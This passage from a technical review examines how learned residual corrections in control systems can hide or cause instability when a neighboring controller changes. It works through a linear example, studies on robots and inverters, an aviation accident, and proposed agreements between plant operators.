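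A rapid motor adaptation module should be less prone to slow drift, because its weights are frozen and its history covers only half a second. This also means it retains no information about the neighbor from more active periods, so during a quiet half-second its latent depends on little more than sensor noise. This is an inference from the design.

### Compensation that runs out of room

An adapting correction can hide a change only while it has enough control authority left to compensate. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, study inverters that lose part of their capacity through faults, weather or cyberattacks. Adaptive controllers are typically designed on the assumption that they have enough capacity to carry out their commands. When an inverter can't deliver, the algorithm may treat the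 remaining voltage error as parameter error and keep adjusting its parameters, which can lead to drift or instability. Dehghani and colleagues argue this but don't simulate it, since they compare their controller only with a fault-tolerant one that switches between prepared configurations.

In one design, a human operator estimates how much capacity remains and decides how far to keep the commands below the physical limit. In simulation, the inverter loses 50 percent of its capacity after 100 seconds and a further 25 percent after 150 seconds, and demand rises after 200 seconds. This design kept the voltage within the acceptable range, while with the fault-tolerant controller it fell below 90 percent of its rated value. But the simulated operator recognizes the first loss immediately, so the simulation does not show how a real operator would notice it.

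Dehghani and colleagues also define a measure of the capacity an inverter has in reserve. A similar measure would be useful alongside any adapting correction, because the reserve can shrink while the voltage on the operator's screen stays steady.

### The field record

None of the studies described so far documents a learned correction that went wrong in ordinary operation because someone changed a neighboring controller. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because few such corrections have run alongside other people's controllers for long, and plant owners don't usually publish their incident logs.

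The closest thing to a field record comes from process plants such as refineries. There, a model predictive controller, which plans its moves with a model fitted to plant data, often sends targets to simpler controllers below it. In *Software that Reduces Maintenance of Multivariable Predictive Controllers*, the software developers Cutler and Cutler describe a tool that updates this model when someone changes the lower controllers.

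Their examples include two targets switched to manual and an unstable temperature loop whose gain an engineer halved. They say that matching the model to the current settings can significantly improve control quality and profitability. They have a stake in the software, but the existence of such a product suggests that plants do run into the problem.

In a documented analogy from aviation, automatic compensation hid a change until the compensation reached its limit, though the change was ice buildup instead of a neighbor's behavior, and a conventional autopilot made the correction instead of a learned controller. On January 9, 1997, Comair Flight 3272 was approaching Detroit on autopilot while a thin layer of rough ice built up on its wings. *Embraer EMB-120RT*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the airplane banked steadily further in a left turn. As the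 bank passed 23 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to counter the roll, but the bank kept increasing. After it passed 45 degrees, the stall warning activated and the autopilot disconnected. The roll quickly reached 140 degrees, and all 29 people on board died in the crash.

The NTSB's *Comair Findings* name inadequate certification standards and procedures for flying in icing conditions as the accident's probable cause. Although the autopilot appeared to be working normally, the investigators concluded that pilots flying by hand would likely have noticed the growing force needed to hold the wheel and changed how they were flying before losing control. They also found that the pilots might have avoided the upset if a warning had sounded when the airplane first exceeded the autopilot's bank limits.

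## Limiting, withdrawing and relearning the correction

An alarm can sound less than a second before a growing deviation becomes dangerous, so some protection must be in place before the neighbor changes. The simplest protection is an authority limit, which bounds how far the correction can move the nominal controller's action. Once the alarm sounds, the system can reduce the correction further or withdraw it. Relearning takes longer and can wait until the plant is steady again.

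### Authority limits

Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, built such a limit into a residual policy for simulated robots. They froze a base policy trained on demonstrations and added the output of a small network to its output. A squashing function keeps the network's output between −1 and 1, and multiplying it by a constant α limits the correction to between −α and α. They also phased in the correction during training. At each step, the robot used the base policy plus the correction with probability ε and the base policy alone otherwise, and ε rose steadily from 0 to 1.

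Yuan and colleagues limited the correction and introduced it gradually so that the algorithm could learn. Large random corrections make a robot fail at precise tasks, which leaves the algorithm with nothing to learn from if only success is rewarded. On two tasks, stacking a cube and pushing a chair, they tried every combination of their method's parts. A correction with neither a limit nor gradual introduction did not improve the base policy enough. The limit was essential, while gradual introduction mainly reduced the practice needed. Final success rates varied little across limits from 0.1 to 0.5 for the chair and from 0.03 to 0.1 for the cube. Smaller limits could lower the final success rate, and larger ones slowed learning.

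A limit chosen for good learning may still allow too much harm when a neighbor changes. In the linear example, suppose the engineer clips the correction +0.6x at ±d, and the neighbor then switches off. While 0.6x is smaller than d, the factor is 1.1 and the deviation grows as before. Above that point, the correction is a constant push:

x′ = 0.5x + d.

The deviation stops changing when x = 0.5x + d, or x = 2d. With d = 3, a deviation of 1 grows past 5 after 17 steps and then settles at 6. A deviation that starts negative settles at −6. The limit turns unbounded growth into a standing error of d/(1 − f), where f is the factor of the nominal loop without the neighbor. A sluggish nominal loop with f = 0.9 would leave an error of 10d.

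A tight limit reduces the error but also interferes more with normal operation. The table assumes noise of variance 1 at each step, as before.

| Limit d | Standing error with the neighbor off | Steps in which the limit acts with the neighbor on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 13% |
| 2 | 4 | about 0.4% |
| 3 | 6 | about 0.0015% |

The limit of 3 barely worsens control while the neighbor runs. If the plant has a safety stop at 10.5, this limit also leaves some room for noise around the standing error. With a limit of 1, the two resting points are so close together that ordinary noise often moves the deviation from one to the other.

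Adding an integral term to the controller, the usual way to remove a standing error, doesn't work here. The term sums up past deviations and pushes against them, which drives the deviation back toward zero, where the correction is no longer at its limit and the loop is unstable again. The deviation would keep swinging across zero.

An authority limit also does little when someone has only retuned the neighbor. With the neighbor's gain at 0.2, the corrected loop is sluggish but stable, and a limit of 3 would act in only about 2 percent of steps. The operator still needs the monitor to detect this case.

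Introducing the correction gradually can also help on the real plant, though this is an inference from the example. Suppose the neighboring controller has been off since training and nobody noticed. If the correction acts in a random half of the steps, the variance of x is 3.7 instead of the expected 1.15, so a monitor can detect the problem while the loop is still stable. The variance grows without limit only if the correction acts in more than about 78 percent of steps.

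### Gates that change the correction's strength

A gate adjusts the correction's strength during operation. The gate in Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, multiplies the correction by a number m that follows the rule

m(t+1) = m(t) + b·I(t) − λ·m(t).

I(t) is 1 if the recent average reward is more than a set margin below the best average so far, and 0 otherwise. b and λ are small constants. The correction therefore grows stronger while the robot keeps performing poorly and fades to zero when it performs well. The program also suppresses corrections that point against the base policy's action overall. It learns the correction online from the difference between the robot's movement and a recording of fault-free movement.

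Jayasinghe and colleagues tested this on simulated running robots with a frozen base policy. The table gives the average reward over 30 runs for a two-legged "cheetah" and a humanoid after three moderate faults.

| Fault | Cheetah, base policy | Cheetah, with correction | Humanoid, base policy | Humanoid, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker motors | 3,612 | 7,239 | 8,168 | 13,981 |
| More joint damping | 5,093 | 7,502 | 10,108 | 15,282 |
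| More ground friction | 11,958 | 19,517 | 11,099 | 19,825 |

The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 4,000 for the humanoid. Removing the correction's reward-driven adjustment lowered the cheetah's rewards by only 3 to 19 percent, so most of the benefit came from the correction itself. In another test, the correction faded quickly after the researchers removed a fault, which would be useful when a neighboring controller returns to its old behavior.

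*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that treats each joint separately. If a joint's correction differs in sign from the base policy's action, the gate multiplies the correction by a fraction below 1. The gate also limits the correction's size, strengthens it when overall performance drops, and strengthens it further for joints with lasting errors.

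In each 5,000-step run of a simulated four-legged robot, the conditions changed at step 500. Recovery time is the number of steps the reward took to regain half of its loss, averaged over 30 trials per condition. With 15 percent more mass, the frozen policy took 1,950 steps and the gated correction took 168. With 2.1 times the friction, the frozen policy did not recover within the run, and the gated correction took 189 steps. The next table shows the friction results as the gate's rules are added one at a time.

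| Rules in use | Steps to recover half the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 or more |
| Size limit | 3,834 |
| Size limit and sign test | 448 |
| The same, with strength adjusted to performance | 409 |
| All of these, with extra strength for joints with lasting errors | 189 |

The sign test made the largest difference here, but with a network four times as wide, the size limit alone reduced recovery time to 777 steps. On a real robot arm whose commands the researchers had weakened, average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps. With ten trials and standard deviations of 244 and 186, that difference is only about one standard error.

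Neither paper tested a change to another controller. All the faults affected the robot's own body, its motors or its contact with the ground. Weakening the motors to 76 percent came closest to a change in a neighboring controller, because retuning a controller below the policy could have much the same effect. The gated correction recovered more slowly from this fault than from the other two in the four-legged robot's main comparison, taking 3,962 steps.

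The gates would also react wrongly to some neighbor changes. Both strengthen the correction when performance drops, but in the linear example the fixed correction causes the drop. With the neighbor off, raising the correction from 0.6x to 0.9x would raise the factor from 1.1 to 1.4, while halving it to 0.3x would lower the factor to 0.8. Strengthening makes sense when the correction is the remedy, but a fixed correction needs a rule that weakens it when the monitor detects a changed neighbor.

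The sign test would suppress the correction in the example, because +0.6x always opposes the nominal −0.7x. This makes the loop safe when the neighbor is absent, but it also removes the correction when the neighbor it was trained with is present. Corrections that pass the test can still do harm. Suppose a correction of −0.5x runs beside a neighbor whose gain has been raised to 1.2. Without the correction, the loop has a factor of −0.7 and is stable. With it, the factor is −1.2 and the loop is unstable.

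### Withdrawing to the nominal controller

For a residual policy, withdrawal means setting its output to zero. In the linear example, this is the right response when the neighbor switches off, because the deviation again halves at each step, apart from noise. A deviation of 3.8, typical at the moment of the alarm, shrinks to 1.9 and then 0.95. But the total command jumps from −0.38 to −2.66, which some actuators can't follow. Fading the correction out over 20 steps avoids the jump, but the deviation then grows for three more steps, to about 4.3, before it starts to shrink.

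Withdrawal can also make a stable loop unstable. The nominal loop is stable for neighbor gains up to 1.5, and the corrected loop for gains up to 2.1. An operator who tuned the neighbor while the correction was running may have settled on a gain of 1.7. The factor is then −0.6 with the correction and −1.2 without it, so a program that withdraws the correction on every alarm would cause the instability it is supposed to prevent. In this example, withdrawal is safe only while the monitor's slope, which is 0.6 minus the neighbor's gain, is above −0.9.

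The nominal controller may depend on the neighbor too. The engineer in the example designed it from a model of the plant alone. If she had instead fitted the model to operating data, she would have found x′ = 0.6x + u and chosen u = −0.1x to get a factor of 0.5. When the neighbor goes off, this controller gives a factor of 1.1, the same as the original nominal controller with its correction. Withdrawing a correction added to it would not fix this, so the plant would need another fallback, such as a safety stop or a person taking over.

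Later training can create the same dependence. In their cerebellar-inspired work, Jayasinghe and colleagues treat a large correction that persists over many runs as a sign that the base policy no longer fits the system. They then train the lasting part into the base policy or a fixed add-on, leaving the correction free to handle new faults. If a neighboring controller caused the correction, this training moves the neighbor's influence into a part that the operator doesn't switch off, so she should keep the old base policy and test it beside the current neighbor.

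A nominal controller can also fail because the plant has changed too much. In Jayasinghe and colleagues' stability-aligned experiments, the gated correction and the frozen policy both failed under the most severe motor change. The correction made recovery faster but did not extend the range in which the robot stayed stable. They acknowledge that their sign test assumes the base policy's action is still broadly stabilizing.

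An operator cannot withdraw an adaptation module by setting its output to zero, because the base policy needs a latent. The operator can instead freeze the latent at its usual value, as in the swap test, but this does not remove any influence the neighbor had on the base policy's weights. For either kind of correction, the swap test's results for the nominal or frozen system show which neighbor variants allow the operator to withdraw the correction.

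### Relearning after a known change

After the plant is stable, the operator can train the correction again beside the new neighbor. This may need a lot of new data. In *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026) present a way to calculate a better starting point, provided the change is known. They describe the other agent's behavior by a parameter p, and update the learner's weights θ with

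θ_new ≈ θ_old + S·(p_new − p_old), where S = −H⁻¹M.

H describes how the expected reward curves with the weights around the old optimum, and M describes how the slope of the reward with respect to the weights changes with p. Together they determine how far the best weights move when the other agent changes slightly.

The method needs the old and new values of p, a policy that was at least locally optimal beside the old agent, a reward that varies smoothly, and a model of how the system responds, including how that response changes with p. Calculating H and M exactly means following the effects of a change through every later step of an episode. Shi, Shishika and Wang follow them for a chosen number of steps and use a fixed estimate of the reward after that. They prove that the error bound never increases with more steps and reaches zero when the calculation covers the whole episode, setting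 aside errors from sampling and from the reward estimate.

The linear example shows the limits of this approach. If p is the neighbor's gain and the training objective penalizes both deviation and effort, S is 0.28 for the correction's gain. The correction drops from +0.6x to +0.49x when the neighbor's gain falls to 0.2, and to +0.43x when the neighbor is turned off. The next table compares average costs (lower is better).

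| Controller | Cost at gain 0.2 | Cost with neighbor off |
|---|---|---|
| Old correction | 5.6 | grows without limit |
| Updated correction | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Nominal controller alone | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Fully relearned correction | 3.2 | 5.5 |

For the smaller change, the update is almost as good as full relearning. For the larger change, it stabilizes the loop, with a factor of 0.93, but withdrawing the correction would be better. The update follows a straight line while the best correction follows a curve, so the update becomes less accurate as the neighbor's change grows.

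Shi, Shishika and Wang tested their method in a pursuit game on a 20-by-20 grid. The learner controls two attackers, one of which secretly holds a key, and a defender tries to stop them. The defender blends two known policies in proportions set by p. One policy uses the defender's beliefs about who has the key, and the other ignores them. In six tests, they changed p by 0.2 to 0.6. Before any further training, the updated policy's average return was 0.21 to 0.66 higher than that of the unchanged old policy. With further training, the advantage lasted in several cases and shrank in others.

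The game is an easier case than most plants because one number describes the whole change and the learner is given its value. A retuned gain could also be a single known number, but a neighboring controller of another make may follow a rule that no setting of the old one can produce. In the linear example, the operator can estimate the new gain from the monitor's slope if the plant itself hasn't changed. Otherwise the operator has to get the value from whoever retuned the controller.

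Relearning can also create a new dependence under some conditions. In the example, the correction relearned with the neighbor off gives a total command of −0.52x. If the neighbor returns with its old gain of 0.6, the factor is 0.08, so the loop remains stable. A correction relearned beside a strong neighbor might not keep the loop stable if that neighbor later changed.

### Online learning that allows for other controllers

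Some controllers can keep learning without assuming how the others choose their actions. *A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control* (Ghai, Madhushani and colleagues, 2022) considers several controllers that share one system and one cost. Each controller knows the system's dynamics and, after every step, sees the others' commands and the cost. It then calculates how the cost would have differed under a different policy of its own, with the others' commands unchanged, and adjusts its policy in the direction that would have lowered the cost.

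For a linear system whose state every controller can observe, the policy acts on the disturbance, not directly on the state. With A for the plant's own dynamics and B for the effect of the commands, the controller calculates the disturbance as

w = x′ − A·x − B·u,

where u contains all the controllers' commands. Unlike the engineer in the linear example, this controller knows both the plant's dynamics and the neighbor's command, so a neighbor that switches off doesn't look like a change in the plant.

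Ghai and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the average cost minus that of the best fixed set of policies chosen in hindsight from a given class. They prove that the group's regret is at most the sum of the individual controllers' regrets, plus a startup term that shrinks over time and a small approximation error. The theorem requires the uncontrolled state to stay bounded and the costs to be convex, meaning that a weighted average of two choices never costs more than the weighted average of their costs. Because each controller uses the commands the others actually sent, the guarantee still applies to the working controllers if others fail.

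Letting each controller minimize its own regret in the usual way isn't enough. Ghai and colleagues give an example with two players who choose numbers y and z and share the cost (y − z)² + 0.1(y² + z²). If both alternate between 1 and −1 in step, the cost is 0.2 each time. If only one switched to always choosing 0, the cost would rise to 1.1, so both appear to be doing well. But if both chose 0, the cost would be zero. The proof avoids this problem by giving each controller only the local slope of the shared cost, which in this example moves both players toward zero.

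One study tested the method on a simulated aircraft with four controllers and set the fourth one's command to zero. It compared the method with a similar one that trains all four controllers as one unit and assumes that the system carries out every command. When the disturbances followed a random walk, the comparison method's cost exploded after the failure, while the version with separate controllers stabilized the aircraft. This is the most direct test in these studies of what happens when one controller stops, but it covers only one aircraft model, and the learner was given the true dynamics.

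The guarantee is harder to use for a plant that is unstable on its own, such as the one in the linear example. Ghai and colleagues explain that the method can be extended to such systems if all controllers share the same observations and know the stabilizing controllers that the others run. This extension doesn't cover an operator who doesn't know what her neighbor runs. Regret is also an average over time, so a low value can hide a brief but dangerous deviation.

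### Agreements between operators

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem, called a correction cascade, in software systems that build one learned model on top of another. An engineer who has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one trains a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. Others may add further corrections on top. This can cause an improvement deadlock, in which improving any one component makes the whole system worse. The paper draws on experience at Google and doesn't measure how often this happens.

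The deadlock also occurs in control. Suppose the engineer in the linear example learns about the neighbor and retunes the nominal controller to −0.1x, which gives a factor of 0.5 beside the neighbor. If the old correction of +0.6x keeps running, the total command is +0.5x and the factor is 1.1, so the loop is unstable even though the nominal controller has improved. Sculley and colleagues describe the same mechanism for data that one system reads from another. If the data had a calibration error, a model trained on it probably learned to allow for the error, and an unannounced fix will disturb the model.

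Their remedies only partly apply here. One is to restrict access to a model's output so that nobody can use it without the owner's knowledge. This doesn't work for a plant, because the neighbor affects every correction that measures the plant, even one that reads none of the neighbor's data. Another is to freeze a copy of the old version and use it until someone has checked the new one. Two versions of a neighbor can't control the same plant at once, but the operator can keep the old version in a simulator for comparisons. They also suggest building the correction into the original model. Merging the correction with the nominal controller would leave fewer parts to keep consistent, but the merged controller would still depend on the neighbor.

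Service-level agreements, which they mention as a guard against unknown users, seem the most useful for control. The terms below are proposals based on the earlier examples and do not describe existing contracts.

1. The neighbor's operator gives notice of planned changes early enough for a swap test. This includes shutdowns, new gains, software updates and new limits or sensors.
2. She agrees on a range of settings within which the correction has passed its tests, and treats anything outside it as a change that needs a new test.
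3. The neighbor automatically reports when it switches off or enters a backup mode.
4. Both operators record which versions and settings of the neighbor, the nominal controller and the correction ran together in training and in each test.
5. They retest together after a change, with and without the correction, and measure how well each controller does its job.
6. The correction's operator also gives notice before changing or withdrawing it, because the neighbor may have been tuned beside it.

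Notice also lets the operators make changes in a safe order. In the linear example, if the neighbor is going to be switched off, the correction's operator should withdraw the correction first. The factor then goes from 0.5 to −0.1, and back to 0.5 when the neighbor stops. If the neighbor stops first, the factor is 1.1 until someone withdraws the correction. When the neighbor comes back after maintenance, the correction should stay off until the neighbor is running again. If the neighbor's gain is going to rise to 1.7 instead, the correction has to stay on, because the nominal controller alone would be unstable with the neighbor at that gain.
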